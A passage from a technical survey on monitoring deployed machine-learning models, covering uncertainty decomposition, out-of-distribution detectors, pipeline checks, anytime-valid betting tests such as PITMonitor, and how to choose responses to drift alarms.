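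A low correlation between the two estimates does not prove that either is right, and with real data nobody knows the true values. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, therefore kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the answers themselves, from random functions with a known amount of noise. This let them calculate the true amounts of noise and of ignorance, meaning what a model could not have known from its training data. They tested 17 methods on 312 such tasks. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for ignorance.

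The results also suggest that estimates of ignorance and noise are less entangled than Mucsányi and colleagues reported, at least under one definition. When ignorance was defined as the range of functions that still fit the training data, its true value had a correlation of 0.42 with the noise. The two estimates from an ensemble of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more entangled than the true values. The worst method's estimates had a correlation of 1.00. All the tasks were regression, where the model predicts a number, so the results do not overturn those for classifiers.

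Wizgall and colleagues prefer a definition that also counts the model's bias, and most methods did worse by that definition. For example, if every member of an ensemble is too simple to fit the data, they can all give the same wrong answer, so their disagreement is low despite the bias.

Two other studies give more reason for optimism. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) compared 19 combinations of methods on three datasets, and ensembles again separated the parts best. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives a text classifier a separate output trained to estimate noise. Removing that output cut the correlation used to judge the noise estimate from 0.785 to 0.356 and left the correlation for the epistemic estimate unchanged. So developers can separate the parts fairly well if they have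 data from which to learn the noise, such as several people's labels for the same text.

*Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024) proposes an experiment in which the developer repeatedly collects more data where the model is uncertain and retrains it. Any uncertainty that this removes came from a lack of training data, and the rest is noise. The process is slow and needs labels. It could also mislead an operator looking for a recording fault, because a model can learn to handle readings mistakenly recorded in Fahrenheit if it sees enough of them. The uncertainty would then disappear, but the feed would still be wrong.

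Even perfectly separating data noise from model uncertainty would not show which of the four causes triggered an alarm. A poor scan contains more noise, but it may also differ from the training scans in ways that make ensemble members disagree. For this reason, *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) does not attribute its uncertainty measures to either source. Valid scans from a new population can also increase disagreement, and concept drift with unchanged inputs increases neither part of the uncertainty.

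### Do detectors find errors or unfamiliar inputs?

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unlike the training data each input seems and rejects inputs with high scores. Some detectors base the score on the model's confidence, and others on a distance such as the Mahalanobis distance. People use them for monitoring on the assumption that models are right about familiar inputs and wrong about unfamiliar ones.

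Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this assumption fails because a model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. In one example, an image classifier had an accuracy of 93.7% on ordinary pictures and 80.4% on brightened ones. If it received 10,000 pictures of each kind, a perfect detector would reject every brightened picture. This would stop 1,960 errors but also 8,040 correct answers, and it would let through the 630 errors on ordinary pictures.

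To test this more widely, the researchers simulated a perfect detector in 54 scenarios, covering new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. Even with new classes, which should be the easiest case because the model cannot label them correctly, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in at least half of the 18 scenarios. These missed errors were all on familiar images. The detector missed more errors in the other scenarios. Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by how many model errors it catches. Of the six real detectors they compared, the one that caught the most errors did not stand out in the usual test with unfamiliar images.

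By the same argument, they advise fitting a detector only to the training cases the model gets right. Developers usually fit it to all the training data. Leaving out the cases the model gets wrong raised the share of errors caught by a simple detector from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built from a classifier can't even reliably find unfamiliar inputs, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. In one test, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The network had learned nothing that separated dogs from cats, so a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

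Another problem with confidence-based detectors is that a model can be unsure about a familiar input and sure about an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so the model is rightly unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues tested how well the detectors separated those pictures from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. When they set the detectors to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 models.

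Measuring epistemic uncertainty does not solve this problem. As the training data grow, fewer models remain plausible and ensemble members agree more, even about inputs unlike the training data. In an experiment with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of such inputs got worse as the training set grew. Training the model to give uncertain predictions on a collection of unrelated images improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy on altered images of the old classes by more than 10%. Improving detection can therefore make a model less robust, and robust training can hide drift, as in the example of the hairline cracks.

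The two criticisms are consistent if detector scores reflect both unfamiliarity and difficulty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) supports this reading. All the detectors tested were much better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones the model got right than from familiar ones the model got wrong.

A wine experiment by Wizgall and colleagues suggests a partial remedy. They trained models on white wines and used the models' epistemic uncertainty to detect red ones. This worked well for most methods as long as the reds had measurements far from those of the whites. When the researchers compared only reds and whites that were equally far from the training data, the best method had an AUROC of 0.67, while a classifier trained on examples of both kinds had one of 0.95. The measurements were therefore enough to distinguish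 the wines, but models trained only on whites could not reliably detect the difference. A monitor that has collected a batch of new data can use such a classifier, as the section on input data described. However, the classifier cannot determine whether the red wines are a valid new population or white wines with faulty records.

### Checking the pipeline

Some recording faults are easy to find without the model. A schema check compares each record with a written description of its fields, including their types, units and permitted values. A range check rejects implausible values. A rule that body temperature must lie between 30 and 45 °C would catch the Fahrenheit fault on the first patient.

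*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* also describes checking that the data is complete, up to date and consistent. In consistent data, for example, the same payment-method code always leads to the same payment type. Modern data systems often already record the details needed for these checks, such as when the software last updated a field and whether a join succeeded.

Those records matter because many faults produce plausible values. A listening time of zero is allowed, so a range check would accept every zero from the failed join. A thermometer that reads one degree too high would raise the predicted infection probability of a patient at 37 °C from 0.38 to 0.50, and no reading would look strange. A limit strict enough to catch this error would also reject real fevers.

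An operator can check the model and its software by running the same saved inputs through the system every day. Because the inputs never change, any change in the answers must come from the model or the software around it. If the answers stay the same while the model's confidence on live data falls, the cause is probably the incoming data. The operator can also run slightly altered copies of the inputs, such as brightened images, to see whether the model is too sensitive to small changes.

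Saved inputs test only the parts of the system they pass through. If they enter just before the model, they skip the thermometer feed and the join, so they can't reveal faults there. Saving raw records and sending them through the whole pipeline tests more of it. If the saved texts always run together in their own batch, they get the same padding every day, which hides the padding fault. Mixing them with live texts would expose it.

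An engineer who suspects a particular fault can test for it by replaying yesterday's inputs through the model with the suspect feature repaired. Converting 98.6 °F back to 37 °C lowers the infection probability from almost 1 to 0.38, and average confidence falls from 100% back to 63%. This shows that the unit change caused the jump in confidence. If confidence fell only to 80%, something else would have changed too.

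A replay requires the correct value, which is easy to recover after a unit conversion error but hard if the original measurement is lost. It also shows only how the outputs change, so the engineer needs labels to learn whether the repair made them more accurate.

### Tracing uncertainty to a feature

When nobody suspects a particular feature, the monitor can look for features that make the model uncertain. Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, developed such a method for regression models. They train many copies of the model, each on a bootstrap sample, a random sample of the training data in which some cases are repeated and others are left out. For each new input, they combine the spread of the copies' predictions with an estimate of the remaining error to get a prediction interval, a range that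 should contain the true value with a chosen probability.

The method uses the same estimate of the remaining error for every input. One interval is therefore wider than another only when the copies' predictions differ more, so the method cannot detect which inputs are noisier.

The researchers first tested whether this uncertainty follows a model's errors. They sorted each of eight datasets by one feature, trained a model on the middle third and tested it on all the data, so the lowest and highest values were outside its training data. They then put the monitor's reading and the true error on a common scale and measured the gap between them. The bootstrap monitor had the smallest average gap for five of six kinds of model, but several of the differences were small. For decision trees, its gap was 0.49, against 0.52 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For random forests, the test had a clearly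 smaller gap, at 0.50 against 0.74, although Mougan and Nielsen describe the two as on par.

They train a second model to predict the uncertainty from the inputs, then explain its predictions with Shapley values to find the responsible features. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over every possible order of adding the features. Suppose the interval for a house price is 10 units wide with normal features, 16 if only the living area shifts, 12 if only the basement area shifts and 20 if both do. The living area adds 6 units when it shifts first and 8 when it shifts second, so its share of the 10-unit increase is 7 and the basement area's is 3.

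In their test on house prices, the researchers shifted the living area, the basement area and a column of random numbers by five standard deviations each. The population stability index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected all three shifts. The Shapley values were large for the two areas and small for the random column, which had no bearing on the price. An engineer who checked the Shapley values would therefore not have to investigate a harmless change, though real shifts are rarely so extreme.

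The method explains the model's uncertainty, so it is useful only if uncertainty rises with error. In the Fahrenheit example, where uncertainty vanishes, there would be nothing to explain. The method also cannot show why a feature matters. An unusually small living area could mean that the agency had started selling small apartments, or that its software had switched from square feet to square meters.

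### Reproducing the fault on labeled data

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* combines these ideas to estimate how much each known fault reduces the model's performance. The engineer reproduces the current faults in old labelled data and measures how well the model performs on it. A demonstration with the streaming service shows that this requires treating faults and population changes differently. The table gives the error in the estimated F1 score for two existing methods and for assuming that nothing has changed.

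| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting gives more weight to subscribers in the old data who listened little. This is right if people really are listening less, but wrong if a failed join has recorded false zeros, because most of the subscribers with those zeros are still active. Optimal transport matches new cases to old ones and carries over the old labels. It assumes that only the recording has changed, so it fails when behavior changes. Neither method works when recording and behavior both change.

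The new method starts with records from the pipeline. If ages are missing for 60% of current subscribers, for example, the engineer deletes ages from the old data until the same share is missing and fills the gaps as the live software does. The engineer then reweights the old cases to match the current population, using only features the fault has not affected. Finally, the engineer runs the model on these altered cases and compares its answers with the old labels to estimate current performance.

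To estimate the benefit of a repair, the engineer runs the test again with one fault removed. If *V* is the model's performance, *G* the current population, *F* the set of current faults and *j* the fault to repair, the gain is

$$\tau_j = V(G,\,F \text{ without } j) - V(G,\,F)$$

The researchers tested the method on 12 public datasets and on data about streaming subscribers, taxi trips and loans, after adding faults to the data. The next table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing.

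| Estimate | 12 public datasets | Subscribers | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old accuracy, unchanged | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| New method, faults only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| New method, population only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| New method, both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both kinds of change gave the best estimate of accuracy in all three columns, but not always the best estimate of other measures. For the F1 score on loans, assuming no change was slightly better. Including the population change reduced the error in estimated repair gains for every dataset, fault and measure reported.

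A simulated 12-week run of the subscriber model shows how an engineer might use the results. In week 6, the join that supplies subscriber profiles failed for many people, but repairing it would have helped little, and a changed payment code was doing more damage. In week 9, correcting the currency units helped most, but a test that ignored the population change estimated that it would do slight harm. By week 12, the listening data were badly out of date, but updating them would have lowered the F1 score because the model would have missed more cancellations.

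The method missed the most serious event, in week 8, when performance fell sharply and the cancellation rate nearly doubled. This would have happened without the added faults, and the researchers did not establish the cause. The labels that revealed the event arrived 37 days later.

The researchers also made the tests easier for the method by assuming that the engineer had correctly identified each fault. When they introduced four faults at once and hid some of them, the estimates became less accurate but remained useful. The researchers did not test what happens when an engineer identifies the wrong fault, and they have not yet tried the method on a live system.

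### What remains ambiguous without labels

| Method | What it can identify | What stays ambiguous without new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting uncertainty into noise and disagreement | Inputs on which ensemble members contradict each other | Whether a fault, a new population or poor training is responsible |
| Out-of-distribution detector | Some unfamiliar inputs | Whether they are faulty or valid, and whether the answers are wrong |
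| Schema, range and consistency checks | Recording faults that break a written rule | Faults with plausible values, and how much harm any fault does |
| Fixed reference set | Changes in the model or its software, and fragility if the set includes altered copies | Whether a change in live data is a fault, a new population or concept drift |
| Replay with a repaired feature | How far a suspected fault explains a change in the outputs | Whether the repair makes the answers more accurate |
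| Bootstrap with Shapley values | Features that make the model uncertain | Whether those features are faulty or have really changed |
| Counterfactual model testing | The estimated cost of each known fault in the current population | Unrecorded faults and concept drift |

None of these methods identifies concept drift, but an operator can look for it by collecting new labels for cases that no known fault has affected. In the streaming example, the pipeline's records show which subscribers the join failed to match. Excluding them leaves the 1,000 who really stopped listening. If 40% of those 1,000 still cancel, the join caused the apparent drift. If only 25% cancel, chance is an unlikely explanation, since the standard error is about 1.5 points. Either the relation between listening and cancellation has changed, or these subscribers differ from earlier ones in some way the service does not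 record.

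## Can alarms be designed to tolerate noisy indicators?

An indicator can cross its limit by chance, so the more often a monitor checks it, the more false alarms the monitor will raise. Suppose a bank tests daily, at the 5% level, whether its fraud classifier's average confidence has changed. Even if nothing changes, the test will raise about 18 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one in the first 14 days is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. A monitor that tests 14 independent features each day at the same level has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm every day.

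Retesting all the accumulated data whenever new data arrive causes the same problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a standard confidence bound that should fail 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they checked it once, but when they rechecked it as the sample grew to 1,000, the share of streams with at least one failure soon exceeded 10%.

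Many companies use a language model, called a judge, to score their product's answers, and they repeatedly run a significance test on recent scores to check whether the judge still agrees with people. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) evaluated this practice and found that the test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

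Frequent false alarms make the real ones less credible. If the classifier develops two real faults a year and the monitor catches both, 18 of its 20 alarms are still false, so an engineer who dismisses every alarm is right nine times out of ten. Singh writes that engineers begin to ignore or disable such a monitor, which is known as alarm fatigue. That is plausible, but Singh's experiment used simulated data and did not study engineers, so it cannot show how many false alarms lead to fatigue. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that a team also loses time and money when it responds to unnecessary alarms.

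### Longer windows, stricter thresholds and persistence rules

One remedy is to average over a longer period. The bank flags 500 payments a day, of which 30% are fraudulent, so daily precision has a standard error of about 2 points. If the monitor raises an alarm when precision falls three standard errors below normal, the drop that triggers it is 6.1 points for a single day and 2.3 points for a seven-day average.

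Longer windows detect small changes sooner but large ones later. If precision drops permanently by 3 points, the daily test takes 16 days on average to detect it, because the alarm goes off only when random variation lowers the measured precision further. The seven-day average takes about six days. If precision drops by 10 points, the daily test almost always detects it the same day, while the seven-day average needs a second day because it still includes days from before the drop.

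Another remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, a bank that runs 14 tests a day could divide 5% by 14 × 365, which gives a significance level of about 0.00001 per test. An indicator then has to move 4.4 standard errors instead of 2 to trigger an alarm, and detecting the same shift takes about five times as much data.

This correction also requires an end date, which monitoring doesn't have. An engineer can instead divide the 5% into ever smaller portions, for example by giving test number *i* a level of 6 × 0.05/(π²*i*²). These levels add up to 5% over an unlimited number of tests, but the hundredth test's level is only 0.000003. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections greatly reduce a test's ability to detect real changes when the test reuses accumulated data. The corrections treat each test as a separate risk, although successive tests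 share most of their data.

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several bad windows in a row. If each window is bad with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average wait for *k* bad windows in a row is

$$\mathbb{E}[T_k] = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{p^k}$$

If an alarm requires three bad days in a row and a healthy model has a 5% chance of a bad day, false alarms occur on average every 20 + 400 + 8,000 days, or about 23 years. The rule also delays real alarms. If a fault makes half of all days bad, a single-day rule takes two days on average to detect it, and the three-day rule takes 14.

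The figure of 23 years holds only if bad days are independent, but a single disturbance can cause several in a row. Kasa and colleagues found that a routine server change can shift a model's confidence while leaving nearly all its answers the same. Suppose a particular server setting makes average confidence look bad for ten days at a time, and these spells account for 5% of all days. The three-day rule will then be triggered about twice a year. Requiring five bad days would not help, because each spell lasts ten. Overlapping windows cause a similar problem, since two seven-day averages calculated a day apart share six days of data.

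### Tolerance bands from perturbed trials

An engineer who knows what disturbances to expect can use the perturbed trials that Kuwajima and colleagues suggested to measure how far those disturbances move an indicator, then set the limits accordingly. In the inspection line example, she takes old images from a period when everything worked, applies one recorded camera setting to a day's batch and counts how many parts the classifier flags. She repeats this with other settings and a new sample of old images each time, so that the results also include ordinary variation in the parts.

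The range of results is the tolerance band. If a normal day's conditions vary in the same way as the trials, the day's count has a 1 in 100 chance of being higher than all 99 trial counts. Daily checks would still produce three or four false alarms a year, so monitoring teams that use a band still need to deal with repeated testing.

A wide band can also hide real faults. The classifier flags 199 of 10,000 parts under normal lighting and 496 under the brighter setting, so the band must reach at least 496. If a supplier then delivers a batch with 250 extra defective parts, the classifier flags about 447 parts, which is too few to trigger the alarm. A more robust classifier would have a narrower band, and 447 would fall outside it. If the camera records its exposure setting, the engineer can also narrow the band without changing the model, by comparing each day only with trials at the same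 setting.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm probability below a chosen level however often the operator checks the results. One way to build such a test is to simulate bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each new observation, it chooses a bet that would be fair, or slightly unfavorable, if nothing had changed. The observation determines a factor *e*, and the monitor multiplies its wealth by that factor:

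$$W_t = e_1 \times e_2 \times \cdots \times e_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e_t \mid \text{past}] \le 1 \text{ if nothing has changed}$$

The factors are called e-values, and the running wealth is an e-process. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If every observation multiplies the wealth by 1.5, it reaches 17.1 after seven steps and 25.6 after eight, which triggers the alarm.

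The guarantee follows from a result called Ville's inequality:

$$P(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}) \le \alpha \text{ if nothing has changed}$$

If many gamblers each start with €1, play only fair games and stop if they reach €20, their average wealth can never exceed €1, so at most one in 20 can ever reach €20. This limit covers all times at once, so the monitor can run its test after every observation, but it must set each bet before the outcome is known.

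Suppose the bank's monitor starts with wealth of 1 and bets each day that an indicator will be above its old median. It multiplies its wealth by 1.5 when it is right and by 0.5 when it is wrong. With no change, each bet has a one-half chance of being right, so the average factor is 1. If a change at the start makes the indicator high on 80% of days, wealth typically reaches 20 after about 16 days. But wealth usually shrinks while nothing changes. After 30 such days it is typically about 0.013, and the same change would then take about 39 days to bring it to 20.

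A betting test can also tolerate a range of normal behavior. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires the chance of ever raising a false alarm to stay below α under every process that the operator's model of normal conditions allows. The inspection line's monitor could treat any flagged share up to 5% as normal by multiplying its wealth by 1.95 for each flagged part and by 0.95 for every other part. The average factor is 1 when the classifier flags 5% of parts and 0.97 when it flags 2%, so the camera setting gives the monitor no expected gain. If the flagged share rises to 10%, the average factor is 1.05 and the alarm typically comes after about 145 parts.

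The guarantee ends with the first alarm. *What Changed?* points out that a monitor that resets after each alarm can raise more false alarms over its lifetime, unless it divides α among the restarts. A bank could set α to 2.5% for the first run and 1.25% for the next, which raises the wealth required for an alarm from 20 to 40 and then to 80. In that study's tests, which used only ten random runs, a betting monitor raised no false alarms, but its delay was 20% longer.

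### PITMonitor and seven other detectors

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, applies this method to calibration. The monitor, called PITMonitor, needs a model that predicts a full range of outcomes with probabilities. For each case, it calculates the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the model gave to an outcome no higher than the one that occurred:

$$U_t = \hat{F}_t(Y_t)$$

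Suppose a model predicts electricity use of 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, and actual use is 110. If the predicted distribution is normal, *U*, the probability it assigned to use of 110 or less, is 0.84. For a calibrated model, the values of *U* spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model becomes overconfident, outcomes fall outside its predicted range too often, and more values of *U* land near 0 or 1.

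PITMonitor ranks each new value among all those so far. If the distribution has not changed, the newest value is equally likely to have any rank. The monitor turns the rank *R* into a number between 0 and 1, using a random number *V* to fill the gaps between ranks:

$$p_t = \frac{R_t - 1 + V_t}{t}$$

If the hundredth value is the 97th smallest, *p* lies between 0.96 and 0.97. With no change, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

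The monitor divides this range into 100 bins and bets more on the bins with higher counts. Each bin's count is 1 plus the number of past values of *p* that fell in it. When a new value falls in a bin with count *c*, the factor is 100 × *c* divided by the total count. After 100 observations the total is 200, so a new value doubles the wealth if it falls in a bin with a count of 4 and halves it if the count is 1.

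Farran deals with losses during quiet periods by starting a new bet at every step *t*, with an initial stake of 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)). These stakes add up to 1. The monitor needs to store only the combined wealth *M*, which it updates as

$$M_t = e_t\left(M_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t(t+1)}\right)$$

A bet that starts late has a tiny stake, so it needs strong evidence to trigger an alarm. A bet that starts at step 2,500 would on its own have to grow by a factor of 125 million. If it multiplies by 1.5 at each step, that takes 46 steps instead of eight.

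Farran compared PITMonitor with all seven drift detectors in river, an open-source library for data streams. One of them, DDM, tracks a model's error rate *p* and its standard error *s*. It records both values when their sum is lowest, and usually signals drift when the current *p* + *s* reaches the recorded *p* plus three times the recorded *s*. DDM takes about 230 answers to detect a jump in the error rate from 10% to 20% if the jump comes after 900 answers, but about 600 if it comes after 9,000, because the older answers dilute the new errors. ADWIN, the detector that Winter and colleagues used, avoids this by discarding old data when it finds a change.

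Of the other related detectors, EDDM measures the distance between errors, and the two versions of HDDM compare averages, one of them giving recent data more weight. Page–Hinkley adds up deviations from a running average, and KSWIN applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a sliding window.

The model was a neural network that predicted a number from artificial data. Its expected calibration error (ECE) before the drift was 0.01. In each of three scenarios, Farran ran the detectors on 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 observations before the drift and 2,500 after it. The table shows the share of streams in which the first alarm came after the drift began and, in brackets, the average delay in observations.

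| Detector | False alarm before drift | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Local drift that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% (77) | 96.2% (189) | 96.2% (1,919) |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% (27) | 99.1% (27) | 99.1% (115) |
| HDDM, plain average | 6.0% | 94.0% (60) | 94.0% (168) | 52.5% (2,032) |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% (405) | 90.0% (666) | 22.0% (2,050) |
| HDDM, weighted average | 90.5% | 9.4% (15) | 9.4% (46) | 9.4% (586) |
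| EDDM | 91.3% | 8.7% (344) | 8.7% (562) | 1.6% (1,759) |
| KSWIN | about 97% | 2.9% (16) | 2.8% (172) | 2.8% (656) |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% (1) | 0.4% (6) | 0.4% (70) |

PITMonitor detected the drift in 96.2% of streams and raised a false alarm first in the other 3.8%, so it never missed a drift outright. ADWIN never did either. KSWIN and Page–Hinkley have low detection rates because they nearly always raised a false alarm first, whereas DDM missed most of the local drifts outright.

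Farran left all seven detectors at their default settings, which an operator would normally adjust. But adjusting a detector to limit false alarms can make it miss real changes. Li tuned a Page–Hinkley detector on streams without drift until it stayed within its false-alarm limit, and it then detected a real change in a judge only 8% of the time. Li's betting test detected the same change in all 60 runs and raised a false alarm on about 3% of unchanged streams.

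ADWIN did better than PITMonitor on every measure in this experiment. Farran argues for PITMonitor on longer streams, because ADWIN limits false alarms only within each window and the number of windows keeps growing. If ADWIN's rate of 0.9% per 2,500 observations stayed constant, about 30% of streams would have a false alarm within 100,000 observations, which is one day of the bank's payments. PITMonitor limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for a stream of any length. Farran did not test this advantage on longer streams.

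PITMonitor also has limits that follow from its design:

- It needs outcomes. A bank that waits weeks for chargebacks would have to add that wait to every delay in the table.
- It detects changes in calibration, so a model that has been overconfident by the same amount since release never triggers it. A model whose calibration improves can trigger an alarm.
- It assumes that the PIT values are independent and share one distribution as long as nothing has changed. A regular weekend effect breaks this assumption, as do shared disturbances.
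- It is slow when drift affects only part of the data. In the local scenario, the drift spread in three stages, and PITMonitor took 1,919 observations on average to react.
- It becomes less sensitive after a long stable period. New values also join the comparison group, so a change gradually comes to look normal. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting them periodically.

After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates when the change began. The estimate was off by an average of 1.2 observations for sudden drift and 6.8 for gradual drift, but by 1,839 for local drift, where it usually fell at the drift's strongest stage instead of its start. An engineer who used that estimate to find which software release caused the change could blame the wrong release.

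### Alarms only for harmful change

A valid alarm may still concern a harmless change. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether a model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance ε that the operator chooses. They calculate an upper bound *U₀* on the error rate before release and an anytime-valid lower bound *L_t* on the error rate since then, and raise an alarm when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

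Suppose the model made 10% errors on 1,000 labeled cases before release. In a similar simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the margin for that sample size was about 2.5 points, so *U₀* is 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds only when the lower bound on the current error rate exceeds 17.5%. An increase to 17% exceeds the tolerance but will almost never trigger an alarm, however many new labels arrive. More labels from before release would narrow the margin.

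The test makes no assumption about the type of shift and works with late labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried it on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only one of the distortions they applied, moving the digits sideways or up and down, consistently raised an alarm, although a person would hardly notice it. In a test with photographs, fog consistently raised an alarm only at its heaviest setting.

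When data keep drifting, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it responds slowly after a long period with few errors. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 1,000 cases, the average takes another 600 cases to pass 17.5%. If the jump comes after 10,000 cases, it takes another 6,000.

Starting a separate test at every step solves this problem but weakens the guarantee. With many overlapping tests, a false alarm will eventually happen, and the operator can control only how long that takes on average. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average wait is at least 1/δ steps, which is only 20 steps at δ = 0.05. Guaranteeing an average of 10,000 steps requires δ = 0.0001, and a betting test that grows by a factor of 1.5 per step would then take 23 steps to raise an alarm instead of eight.

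*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method for finding when a change begins, and its expected delay is shorter for more harmful changes. Other successors are designed to need fewer labels. Zhang and colleagues supplement a few true labels with estimated ones, which can come from the monitored model's own confidence. In one image test, this brought the alarm forward from about step 790 to about step 760. But they allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, so a bank that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

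### Matching the response to the evidence

An alarm doesn't determine what to do next. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that chooses among seven responses, from doing nothing to retraining. The controller uses input drift, the model's uncertainty and late labels to estimate how likely each type of drift is. It then labels a random sample of recent cases to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate.

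If the bound is below a limit (20% in the experiments), the model keeps running and the controller chooses a minor fix such as recalibration. If the bound is above the limit, the controller sends selected cases to people and schedules retraining or a rollback to an earlier version. The controller requires evidence of safety before the model may continue normally, whereas the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas requires evidence of harm before it raises an alarm.

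That evidence can be expensive. For *n* labels at step *t*, the controller adds this margin to the measured error rate:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\,\delta_t}}, \qquad \delta_t = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

With δ = 0.05 and 100 labels at step 1,000, the margin is about 37 points, so the controller would hand over cases even if all 100 answers were right. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 1,600 labels, although a correction lowers this number when the sample covers much of the recent data. Because labels arrive late, the bound describes the period before the delay, not the present.

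Lamaakal and colleagues compared several strategies on three data streams. On images of tissue from different hospitals, the error rate exceeded the limit on 46 steps when the monitor only raised alarms, on seven when the controller acted without the error bound, and on none when it used the bound. Recovery took 210, 98 and 62 steps, respectively.

The first of those figures is of little use for judging alarms in practice, because nobody responded to the alarms. The reported costs also do not fit the stated prices. Adapting the model costs 1 unit per step, yet the reported total for adapting at every step was 58 units on a stream where recovery alone took 74 steps. The experiment therefore supports checking the error rate before choosing a response but is weak evidence about the cost.

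When an estimate gives both a lower and an upper bound on the error rate, a sensible rule is to label more cases if the acceptable limit falls between them. Suppose the limit is 15% and a random sample puts the error rate between 6% and 18%. The sample doesn't show whether the model is within the limit. While more cases are being labeled, a hospital might pass doubtful cases to staff, and a music service might let the model keep running.

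Li's monitor increases labeling as evidence builds up. If *W* is the current wealth and π₀ the minimum labeling rate, the next case has a labeling probability of

$$\pi = \pi_0 + (1-\pi_0)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{W}{\text{alarm threshold}}\right)$$

If the minimum labeling rate is 10%, the rate rises to 55% when the wealth is halfway to the threshold. The test remains valid because the rate depends only on past evidence. In simulations, this approach cost 21% to 28% as much as having the expensive judge score everything, but it took longer to detect drift. For the faintest drift, it did no better than a fixed labeling rate with the same budget.

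The operator should also check that the labels can still be trusted. A company that confuses a change in the judge with a change in the product may withdraw a good product or keep a bad one. Li has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already labeled. Only a change in the judge can alter those scores. After a stricter scoring prompt disturbed the main monitor, this check identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The monitor sometimes needs up to 300 more cases before it can attribute a change to the product.

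The next table lists the evidence that would justify each response, along with the prices Lamaakal and colleagues set. They set no price for inspecting the data.

| Response | Price in units | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the data and software | – | A broken data rule, or an indicator outside its tolerance band |
| Label a random sample | 0.05 per label | An alarm that inspection can't explain, or an error estimate too uncertain to act on |
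| Recalibrate | 0.2 | New labels show that confidence no longer matches accuracy, but the answers are still good enough |
| Hand cases to people | 0.3 | The error rate may exceed the limit, and mistakes are costly |
| Roll back | 1.5 | The trouble began with a new model version, and the old one does better on recent labeled cases |
| Retrain | 12 | New labels confirm that the relation between inputs and answers has changed, and the data are correctly recorded |

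When the error bound exceeds the limit, the controller schedules a rollback regardless of the likely cause, provided enough time has passed since the last one. If fraudsters have learned to imitate grocery purchases, an older version of the classifier will probably miss the fraud too. Retraining would help, but only once the bank has enough labeled examples of the new fraud.

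## Do confidence signals work better for monitoring language models?

A fraud classifier gives one of two answers, so a chargeback is enough to show that it was wrong. A bank's chatbot can word the same correct answer in many ways, and it may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Checking whether each answer is right also requires reading it, and at high volumes another language model usually does this, with mistakes of its own.

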